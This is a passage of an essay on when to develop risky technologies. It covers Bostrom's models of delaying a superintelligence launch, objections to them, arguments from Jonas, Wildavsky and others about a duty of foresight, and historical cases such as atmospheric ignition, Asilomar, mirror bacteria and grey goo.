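which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The 40 is the world's life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, minus its median age of a little over 30, rounded. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that death rate for ever would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, which is roughly 1,400.

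The threshold stays high even if medicine achieves much less. It is 80% with 200 years of life instead of 1,400, and 33% with 60 years. The threshold is more sensitive to impatience. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the year before, Bostrom's formulas give 44%, even with the full 1,400 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 72%.

In this model, as in Jones's second, people can only choose between going ahead now and never doing so. In Bostrom's next model, they can wait while safety work reduces the risk by the same percentage every year. The table shows how long it is best to wait according to his formula, without discounting.

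| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk 5% today | Risk 20% today | Risk 50% today | Risk 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. If the work is fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it is very slow, many would die before it reduced the risk much.

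The formula amounts to a rule. If P is the chance of catastrophe at launch, people should keep waiting as long as

yearly fall in P > m₀·(1 − P) − m₁

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The right-hand side is roughly the chance that someone dies during a year's delay and misses a launch that would have saved them. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%. At a risk of 20%, another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 1.9 percentage points.

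But 2.5% is far too high for a short delay. It comes from assuming that people of every age are equally likely to die in a given year, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, in a population of 8.3 billion, implies a rate of about 0.75% a year. Delay would still mean more deaths, but over the next few years only about a third as many as the model implies. With the lower rate, the formula's best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer is slightly shorter, since the people now alive will be older by then.

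The benefits of speed fall very unevenly. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone, so waiting a few years adds almost nothing to her risk of dying, while an 85-year-old may not live that long. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off favors launching sooner.

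### A short pause near the end

The pace of safety work probably changes over time. Bostrom expects it to be moderately fast before a superintelligent AI exists, because researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and get its help, so he expects several weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, followed by a gradual slowdown.

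By the rule above, pausing during the rapid period is well worthwhile. If safety work cuts a 20% risk by 70% a year, a month of waiting lowers the risk by nearly two percentage points. At 2% a year, a whole year of waiting lowers it by only 0.4 points. Bostrom sums up the model's results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many versions, the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years after the AI exists but before its full release. In some, it is even better to speed up the earlier work to reach the rapid period sooner.

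Safety tests strengthen the case for deciding late. When developers in Bostrom's model don't know how dangerous their AI is, they do better to base the launch date on test results than to fix it in advance. They launch early if the AI keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The plan depends heavily on the burst of safety progress that Bostrom conjectures. It also requires someone to be able to pause at the critical moment. He thinks a leading developer could use its head start to do this without a new authority to enforce the pause, but he notes that any such lead is now only a few months. If rivals would not wait, developers who had moved quickly until then might have no time to slow down.

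### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that a patient agrees to her operation, while nobody has asked the world's population whether to build superintelligence. He would not require everyone's consent, which would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of humanity should agree first. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. One possible reply is that a ban would also lead to deaths among people who never agreed to it. This reply weakens consent as an argument for never building superintelligence, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide for everyone else.

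Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts the length and quality of people's lives instead of what they want. Many people care about what happens to humanity after their death, and Häggström thinks most would reject even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but only among those already alive. He expects its effects roughly to cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers.

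Concern for later generations can change the result a great deal. Suppose that each person values humanity's survival as much as W extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The threshold in the simple model then becomes

1,360/(1,400 + W)

If W is zero, this is 97%, as before. If people care about humanity's survival as much as about living another 1,400 years themselves, it falls to 49%. If they care ten times as much, it falls to 9%. Nobody knows what W is for most people. Researchers could survey them, but answers about such an unfamiliar choice might not be reliable.

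Jones's model has a related problem. Like Bostrom, he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of people. Each person's risk is the same, but in the second case civilisation continues. Jones mentions that many people feel the two should not count equally, and that treating them differently could lower the acceptable risk.

Bostrom cautions that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He leaves future generations to later work, and he warns that a badly run pause could push research into the military or less careful countries. Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while others act on it. Philosophers often work out what one moral view implies, and Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle.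 But "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is advice, and readers could easily remember it without the assumption behind it. Anyone who gives future generations substantial weight cannot rely on the 97% figure.

The four main calculations differ most in these respects:

| | Whose welfare counts | How it values extra consumption | What delay achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy | People now and later, with the long-run future entered as a number of years of present welfare | Combines gains in income with gains in health | Postpones new biological dangers, perhaps until something can prevent them |
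| Jones, on growth | People now and later, usually with a discount | Each doubling adds the same amount if γ is 1, and less and less if γ is higher | Nothing, because the choice is now or never |
| Growiec and Prettner | Humanity as a whole | Wellbeing has a ceiling in the main version | The main options are to pay for safety or not to build the AI |
| Bostrom | Only people now alive | Only as part of the quality of life | Allows safety work to continue while people die of other causes |

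## Whether power creates a duty to look ahead

Clancy, Jones, Bostrom, and Growiec and Prettner all start their calculations from an estimate of how dangerous a technology is. Producing that estimate takes money and sometimes time. The moral case for foresight is that people with the power to do enormous harm owe it to everyone else to find out how dangerous their technology is. There are four separate arguments for this duty, which a trend line cannot establish. They are based on power, speed, irreversibility and the lack of consent. Some of them also support deliberation, which means deciding collectively whether and how to proceed before going ahead.

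### Jonas on power and knowledge

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known argument from power in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). Jonas (1973) set out its core in *Technology and Responsibility*. For most of history, he reasoned, the effects of people's actions were nearby and short-lived. A good person had to understand the situation at hand, and nobody blamed her for what a well-meant, well-considered act led to generations later. The effects of modern technology reach across the planet and far into the future, and they accumulate in ways people often cannot undo. If responsibility reaches as far as the effects of our actions, it now extends to people who will live long after us.

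Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also made knowledge of distant effects "a prime duty", so that ignorance no longer excuses anyone. He addressed his imperative to governments more than to individuals, because the danger comes from what millions of people do together. He admitted that people will never fully meet the duty to know, since their ability to predict falls behind their ability to act. So he argued that they must also recognise how little they know and restrain their power accordingly.

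It is harder to say why humanity has to continue at all. Immanuel Kant tested actions by asking whether a person could, without contradiction, want everyone to act on the same principle. Jonas conceded that this test doesn't help, because humanity could come to an end without contradiction. He looked for an answer in metaphysics instead. Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* that Jonas's later book treats the capacity to have purposes as good in itself, and plainly better than a world without purposes. But Jonas admitted in an endnote that this exploits a "spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks Jonas needed a rational metaphysics and never really showed that there could be one.

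The ordinary rule against negligence is enough to support a duty to look ahead, without Jonas's metaphysics. A builder has to survey the ground before putting up a tower, whatever he believes about purpose, because the tower could fall on somebody. The same rule covers a technology that could kill people now alive or their grandchildren. Jonas needs the metaphysics only for his stronger claim that humanity must go on existing.

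Jonas also wanted to protect more than survival, as the word "genuine" suggests. In 1973 he asked whether it would be good for people to stop ageing, since a world without death would have no room for children. Longer lives are the main benefit in Bostrom's case for superintelligence, whereas Jonas would have included them among the things to investigate. One can accept his duty to investigate without agreeing with him about what is worth preserving.

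### Whether anyone can know enough

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and some philosophers think that foreseeing distant effects is impossible. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and Lenman argues that we are in the same position with nearly everything we do, because small acts change who is born and those changes spread for ever.

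Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that much of this ignorance is harmless. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great doctor. The two possibilities cancel out, so he can judge the act by the effects he can see. Greaves thought the serious trouble arises when people have good reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no way to weigh them. For instance, a charity that saves children from malaria also changes the size of the future population, and there are arguments both that this is good and that it is bad.

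Trying to foresee a danger can itself be risky, and it isn't always clear that the benefits justify the risk. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development began a $125 million programme to find unknown viruses in wild animals, so that the world could prepare for them. Critics argued that collecting the viruses could start an outbreak, and that publishing a list of the most dangerous ones would help anyone who wanted to cause a pandemic. The agency ended the programme in 2023.

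Still, cluelessness varies greatly between cases. Molina and Rowland could predict what chlorofluorocarbons would do to the ozone layer without knowing who would be born in 2100. When people understand how a technology could cause a disaster, they have something to investigate. Lenman is probably right that there is little to find when they have only a vague feeling that a technology might turn out badly in a thousand years. The duty is therefore narrower than Jonas hoped, since it requires people to investigate only where they could learn something, and to check first whether the investigation is itself dangerous.

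### Berger's headlights

The French philosopher and senior civil servant Gaston Berger developed the idea of foresight in the 1950s, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Does foresight really have a scientific basis*. He linked the need for foresight to speed. In his comparison, as Calay, Claisse and colleagues summarise it in *Qu’entend-on par « attitude prospective » ?*, a car going faster and faster at night on an unknown road needs headlights that reach farther and farther, so that the driver can anticipate obstacles and avoid an accident.

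If the car's speed is v and the driver always takes a time R to react, the car covers a distance

d = v·R

before she does anything. The distance she has to see therefore grows in proportion to the speed. A real car also needs room to brake, and that part grows with the square of the speed:

d = v·R + v²/(2b)

Here b is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and has good brakes, which slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, she has to see about 35 metres ahead at 50 km/h and nearly three times as far, about 97 metres, at 100 km/h.

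For technology, R is the response lag, and the distance is how much the technology changes before a safeguard takes effect. A government that takes two years to respond needs two years' notice however fast the technology changes. But if the doubling time is four months, its forecasters have to describe technology six doublings beyond what they know. Technology also has a braking distance if people come to depend on it, because it is then harder to change, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma.

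The comparison with driving can support an argument for slowing down, but it gives no reason to prefer that to better forecasts or faster responses. Many American states require drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see. Similarly, if forecasters can see H doublings ahead and a response takes L years, people get enough warning only when the doubling time is at least L/H years. With a two-year lag and forecasts that are good for two doublings, that is one year. When progress is faster than this, society can improve its forecasts, respond more quickly or slow down.

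It also assumes there is something on the road. Berger seems to have cared at least as much about where the car was going. Millénaire 3 (2012), a publication from Greater Lyon, quotes him as saying that foresight means seeing "that there is a future to be made".

### Recovering instead of predicting

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies should rely much less on anticipation, which means preventing dangers before they do damage, and more on resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear. He thought anticipation wastes money on disasters that never happen. Resilience, in his view, comes from wealth, knowledge and adaptable institutions, which are useful against almost any danger. He also argued that people learn what is dangerous by trying things, so a society that refuses to risk any error stops learning and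 ends up less safe. He accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict well.

Suppose people can think of 100 disasters, only one of which will happen, and they can't tell which. Preventing each one costs 1, and repairing the damage from the real one would cost 30. Preventing them all would cost 100, so waiting and repairing is much cheaper. If a study could cut the list to 20 without losing the real one, prevention would cost 20, and the study would be worth up to 10. Wildavsky in effect doubts that studies often narrow the list that much.

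The weak point in the comparison is the 30. Nobody can repair the damage if everyone is dead, so the comparison fails for existential catastrophes, which are the subject of the argument about accelerating technology. Some kinds of resilience also require foresight. A country will not stockpile several years' worth of food unless somebody has worked out why its harvests might fail. Wildavsky's argument is a good reason not to try to predict everything. Forecasters who accept it would concentrate on disasters that people could not recover from and leave most of the others to trial and error.

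### The value of waiting to find out

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason for caution that applies even to people who don't fear or dislike risk. Their paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, is about whether to develop a piece of wild land. Building would destroy the wilderness permanently, but developers who wait can still build later. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has an extra value because they can use what they learn when they decide. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value.

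An example shows how much looking ahead can matter. A technology might have a 95% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 5% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100 instead. Waiting for a study would reduce the benefit to 9.

| Choice | Result if harmless (95%) | Result if dangerous (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait, and learn whether it is dangerous | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |
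| Wait, learn nothing, then go | 9 | −100 | 3.55 |
| Finish the study before the planned launch | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Never go | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting nearly doubles the average if the study settles the matter, and it is a mistake if the study reveals nothing. Real studies fall in between. If q is the chance that the study detects a danger that is really there, and it never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth

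3.55 + 5q

This exceeds 4.5 when q is more than 0.19, so a study that would catch only one danger in five is just about worth the wait. A perfect study would be worth the wait even if waiting used up half the benefit.

The simplest argument for starting a study early is the best case in the table, where people finish the study in time and it causes no delay. Early study isn't always possible, because some dangers appear only when a technology is in wide use. People may then learn more from a small, reversible trial than from any amount of waiting.

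The result also depends on the assumption that only going ahead can cause an irreversible loss. Suppose waiting carries its own 5% chance of losing 100, perhaps because the technology would have stopped an epidemic. Waiting for a perfect study is then worth only 3.55, and people should go ahead now.

### Listening to the worst forecast

Jonas went further than Arrow and Fisher. He wrote in the later book that people should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", because so much is at stake and they predict so badly. Part of his reasoning, as Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains in *The Heuristics of Fear*, is that people know what they don't want much sooner than what they do want, so they should consult their fears first. Jonas thought ordinary fear would largely guard against nuclear war. He worried more about slow environmental ruin, which frightens hardly anyone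 because it will happen to strangers. He therefore argued that people have a duty to imagine such distant harms and a second duty to let themselves be moved by them.

This is sensible advice about what to study, but as a rule for decisions it can be worse than not looking ahead at all. Suppose ten advisers study the technology in the table. They never miss a real danger, but each independently has a 10% chance of condemning a harmless technology. If the technology is harmless, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will condemn it. People who always obey the gloomiest adviser get an average of about 3.0, less than the 4.5 they would get by going ahead without asking anyone.

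The rule does better as the stakes rise. If the loss is greater than about 130, rather than the 100 in the example, obeying the gloomiest adviser is better than asking nobody, and the loss from extinction might be far greater than that. The example is partly unfair to Jonas, because he restricted the underlying prohibition to cases in which the existence or essence of humanity is at stake. But counting how many advisers object, and asking why, would usually be better than obeying the gloomiest one.

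"The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," Jonas wrote in reply to people who mock alarmists when nothing happens. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes the passage. His reply is fair when people acted on the warning, but it would equally excuse a false alarm. Distinguishing the two requires something more, such as evidence that the danger was real and that the response removed it.

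Jonas also wondered whether leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good, and whether only a tyranny could impose the necessary sacrifices. Critics have called him an authoritarian for this, but Dinneen thinks he meant the remarks to frighten readers into changing voluntarily while they still could. Whatever he intended, deception would ruin foresight, because an alarm that leaders sound whether or not a technology is dangerous carries no information. In the example, people who ignore such an alarm get 3.55 and people who obey it get nothing.

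### Precaution and its opposite

Many writers credit Jonas with the precautionary principle, which governments have adopted in several versions. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration states that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists and campaigners in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Bertrand argues that Jonas's rule differs from the legal principle, which leads to provisional measures that governments adjust as the science improves. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, and for him the mere possibility of the worst was enough to justify caution.

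The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including the bans it is used to justify, because those bans might also do serious harm. Banning genetically modified crops may prevent some unknown harm, but it may also leave people hungry. Rejecting nuclear power avoids one danger but may mean burning more coal. Sunstein suggested that people think the principle tells them what to do only because they notice the vivid risks and overlook the rest.

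Sunstein's objection works against the strong version of the precautionary principle, and it explains why anyone arguing from precaution to restraint must first compare the risks of restraint with the risks of going ahead. It doesn't work against the Rio version, which says only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, or against studying the risks on both sides. Sunstein himself proposed a limited "anti-catastrophe principle" for worst cases to which nobody can assign a probability, as long as people also consider what the precautions would cost and what new dangers they would create.

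The philosopher Max More wanted to replace precaution altogether. He based his "proactionary principle" (2004) on the freedom to innovate, which he considers essential to humanity. Under the principle, people should count the opportunities lost through restrictions as fully as the harm a technology does, and those who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proof. He thought that precaution meant considering only what could go wrong, and that it would have blocked much of the progress that has made people healthier and richer.

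In the example, a good study does better than placing the burden of proof on either side. If innovators must prove that the technology is safe and cannot, it never arrives and the result is 0. If opponents must prove that it is dangerous and cannot, it goes ahead at once and the result is 4.5. More's approach does better in that comparison, but if the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, going ahead would be worth −40.5 and his approach would do far worse. A fixed burden of proof is a poor rule when the stakes differ this much from case to case. More's principle also tells people to assess risks objectively and comprehensively before they decide, so he and Jonas agree on the need for foresight but disagree about what to do when it finds nothing certain.

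### Very small chances of very large losses

If a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough, as Jonas held, anyone can stop any project by describing a conceivable route from it to extinction. Weighing each loss by its probability doesn't prevent this when the possible loss is large enough. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, a one-in-ten-billion chance of losing them counts for as much as the certain death of a million people. Anyone defending the story can offset doubts about its probability by claiming that more lives are at stake. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

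Small risks add up across many projects, as they do across many actors. Ignoring every probability below, say, one in a million sounds like a sensible solution, but that rule would allow every one of those projects.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) shows that every way of weighing small chances of enormous value has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose a person is certain to get something good, and someone offers to make it vastly better if she accepts 99% of her current chance of getting it. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one. After a thousand such trades, she has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of something unimaginably good and will almost certainly get nothing. If she stops at some point, she turns down an enormous improvement to avoid a tiny extra risk. Both choices seem wrong, but to avoid both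 she would have to give up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A remote danger is a much better reason to investigate a technology than to halt a whole industry. Bare possibilities of harm tend to be matched by bare possibilities of benefit, since a machine that might conceivably destroy the world might also conceivably save it. We need evidence of a mechanism to give one possibility more weight than the other. When physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, they continued the project but took the idea seriously enough to do the calculation. Even a remote danger can justify a few weeks of a few experts' time, and their answer will usually make the danger look either more serious or more remote.

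Most of the case for foresight doesn't involve tiny probabilities. Ord estimated the risk at one in six, and even if that is a hundred times too high, the risk is still about one in 600.

### People who have no say

Jonas noted that the traditional rules of morality were about people who share "a common present". People who will be born in 2150 can't complain, refuse or retaliate as a neighbour can, and neither can today's infants. People who gain from a risk are likely to underrate it when others would bear it. That is a reason to look harder, and to let somebody who doesn't stand to gain check the results.

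The argument that we should stop because future people have not consented is open to the same reply as Häggström's objection, since they have not agreed to a slower world either. If their consent were necessary, nobody may do anything that has lasting effects or refrain from doing it. Extinction adds a further puzzle, because people who never exist have no rights to violate.

Jonas answered the puzzle by denying that the duty is owed to particular future people. In a passage Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, he says the first duty is to keep responsibility possible in the world, which requires that people exist. Readers who don't find this convincing can say instead that the duty is owed to people alive now, most of whom have no say in what laboratories on another continent do.

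A guardian is a better model than a contract for the duty to future generations. Parents can't ask a baby whether it wants an operation. They have to find out the risks, listen to someone with nothing to gain from the decision, and choose for the child's sake rather than their own convenience. They may then consent to the operation. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who speaks for future generations in a similar way. The commissioner can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot veto their decisions.

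### From looking to deciding to holding back

The arguments from power and speed support little beyond foresight. A company could satisfy both by thoroughly studying its own product and preparing for what it finds, without asking anyone's permission or delaying its work.

Option value also supports deliberation, because a study is worth something only if its findings could lead people to decide against launching. In the example, people who would launch regardless of the findings get 3.55, the same as if the study had found nothing. Somebody must therefore be able to stop the launch just before the irreversible step, and must not have already decided whether to do so. The lack of consent is a reason not to leave that decision to the developer alone.

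None of the four arguments is enough to justify restraint. In the example, never going ahead is better than going now only if the chance of the loss is above 9.1%. Even then, people might do better to investigate first. Someone who starts at 15% and waits for a study that would catch half of all real dangers should lower her estimate to 8.1% if the study finds nothing. The benefit is now down to 9, which puts the break-even point at 8.3%, so she should go ahead. To justify lasting restraint, its advocates have to show that the chance of the loss is still above the break-even point after people have learned what they can, that holding back would prevent the loss, and that it wouldn't cause comparable losses.

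The case for foresight also depends on how well people can predict dangers, which moral argument can't establish. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the study would catch at least one real danger in five.

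## How to test whether foresight works

Nobody knows what share of real dangers early study catches. When people heed a warning and nothing goes wrong, the warning may have worked or the danger may never have existed. The best-documented cases are also ones in which somebody looked for a danger early, so they leave out misses such as chlorofluorocarbons, which had been around for more than forty years before anyone worked out that they would damage the ozone layer. For each case, we can still ask whether the people who studied the possible danger got the facts right, whether a different finding would have changed what anyone did, and how much the work cost.

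### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, three years before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a bomb might be hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. They concluded that this would not happen.

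The worry involved a specific mechanism. When nitrogen nuclei in very hot air collide, they can fuse and release energy, which heats more air. But hot air also loses energy, mainly as radiation from its electrons, and the atmosphere is too transparent to trap it. The physicists therefore had to compare two rates:

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

If this is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

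Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in August 1946, in Los Alamos report LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that the reaction rate was about as high as the size of the nuclei allowed and that all the energy stayed where the reaction released it. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or over 100 billion degrees.

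The factor of 1.6 came from worst-case assumptions, though it would be alarming as a best estimate. Heating enough air to that temperature would also have required a bomb that completely fissioned about 1,500 tonnes of material, whereas the 1945 test fissioned roughly one kilogram. Even a bomb that big would fail to ignite the atmosphere, because the electrons in such a large fireball would lose still more energy to light, according to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

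The three physicists allowed for a remote chance that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ruled out a self-sustaining explosion in the air or the sea. They found that igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the water contains.

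Checking whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere took a few experts a little time and did not delay the bomb. Their answer was right, but the atmosphere would have been just as safe if nobody had done the calculation. It's unclear how closely LA-602, written a year after the Trinity test, follows the reasoning the physicists relied on beforehand. Secrecy kept outsiders from checking that reasoning before the test.

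The method is still worth copying. LA-602 assumes the more dangerous possibility wherever the facts were uncertain, so most of its possible errors would have overstated the danger. The physicists who underestimated Castle Bravo did not take this precaution.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to recombine DNA in test tubes. One fear, described in The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, was that *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut, might pick up dangerous genes and transmit cancer. Biologists discussed the hazards at a conference in June 1973. In April 1974, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the biochemist Paul Berg led a National Academy of Sciences committee that proposed a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments. The committee also called for an advisory body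 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and for the meeting held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

The moratorium covered two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. It lasted about seven months, from the committee's public letter in July 1974 to the end of the conference. The scientists at Asilomar then agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the estimated risk, partly by using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They continued to defer a few experiments, such as cloning genes from highly dangerous pathogens. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) received formal approval that May.

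The fear about cancer now looks mostly mistaken. In 1979 NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into laboratory *E. coli*. Mice given the live bacteria did not catch the virus, except at very low rates in some versions of the experiment. NIH relaxed its rules in stages from that year on. Half a century of genetic engineering, much of it under far lighter precautions, has caused no known epidemic. That doesn't prove every experiment on the 1974 list was safe, because some of the most dangerous ones stayed under tight control.

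Asilomar was therefore probably a false alarm about its most famous danger, but it did little harm. It may even have helped the field, since the scientists showed that they could restrain themselves and persuaded many people to let the research go on. They did not persuade everyone, and in 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for some months. The scientists' own pause also depended on people being willing to cooperate, and at about the same time the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

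### The warning against mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" units and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. It could not evolve from existing life, and nobody can build one yet. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued against ever creating one. Some of its 38 authors had hoped to create such organisms, and most had at first doubted that they could pose a major risk.

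Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect natural bacteria could not infect it, and many other predators might not eat it. It might still find enough food, because *E. coli* and many other bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

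Experiments support part of the concern about mirror life. Mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. But nobody has tested a whole mirror organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that nobody can confirm some of the worst possibilities, such as uncontrolled spread in the wild, without making one.

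Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away. They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating them, and funders to say they would not support it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They said compelling evidence that mirror bacteria were safe would change their view. They recommended no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine.

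The response has been quick. After a meeting in February 2025, again at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it posed no severe risk. Two of the warning's authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research with that goal had stopped. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. In July, 19 months after the warning, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

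The US rule has large gaps. Stopping privately funded work would require further legislation, and the policy generally doesn't cover purely computational design. No binding global ban exists. The agreement to stop may also be less complete than it seemed in 2025. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. If an international treaty took 13 years from the 2024 warning about mirror life, as the Montreal Protocol did from the ozone warning, it would arrive in 2037, while a mirror cell, estimated in 2024 to be "at least a decade" away, could be possible by 2034.

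Scientists also disagree about where off-limits research should begin. The *Science* paper draws the line at the complete mirror genome or protein set. According to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists would draw it earlier, at the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Such a ribosome could be very useful for making mirror drugs, so the earlier line would mean giving up more potential benefits.

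The warning against making mirror bacteria has done little harm so far, because the bacteria offer few benefits that chemists can't get in other ways. It is too early to say whether the warning has made anyone safer. If nobody has made a mirror bacterium by 2050, the reason could be the warning or the difficulty of the task. Researchers can test part of the argument sooner by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which requires no mirror organism.

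### The nanomachines that never came

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours there would be about 69 billion (2^36), and in less than two days they would outweigh the earth if they had enough material. He warned that such machines could reduce living things to dust. This scenario became known as "grey goo", and Joy brought it to a much wider public in 2000.

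Drexler's arithmetic was correct, but it left out how to build the machine and how it would find energy and materials. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could not place atoms as they would need to, because their mechanical fingers would also be made of atoms and would be too fat and too sticky. Robert Freitas, who took the danger seriously, calculated in 2000 that machines consuming the living world would give off a great deal of heat. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months, which would leave time to notice them. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that self-replicating machines were likely in the foreseeable future, and recommended paying more attention to whether ordinary nanoparticles are toxic. Drexler argued that year that manufacturing did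 not require free-roaming replicators.

Nobody has proved that self-copying assemblers are impossible, but Joy's warning was a false alarm about timing, because the rough date he gave has passed. The alarm did little damage because hardly anyone acted on it. A ban limited to these assemblers would have sacrificed little, since nobody knew how to make one, but a broad retreat from nanotechnology might have deprived the world of the lipid particles that carry the mRNA in some Covid-19 vaccines.

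Mirror bacteria raise a similar fear of something that copies itself and has few natural enemies. The main difference is that we already know from ordinary bacteria that a self-copying cell of that size can live on what it finds around it.

### What the forecasters got right and wrong

For most technologies nobody can do a calculation like the one in LA-602, so people ask forecasters instead. The largest test of their judgement on these questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which also supplied Clancy's risk figures. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. They forecast first alone, then with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, rewarded both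 accuracy and reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

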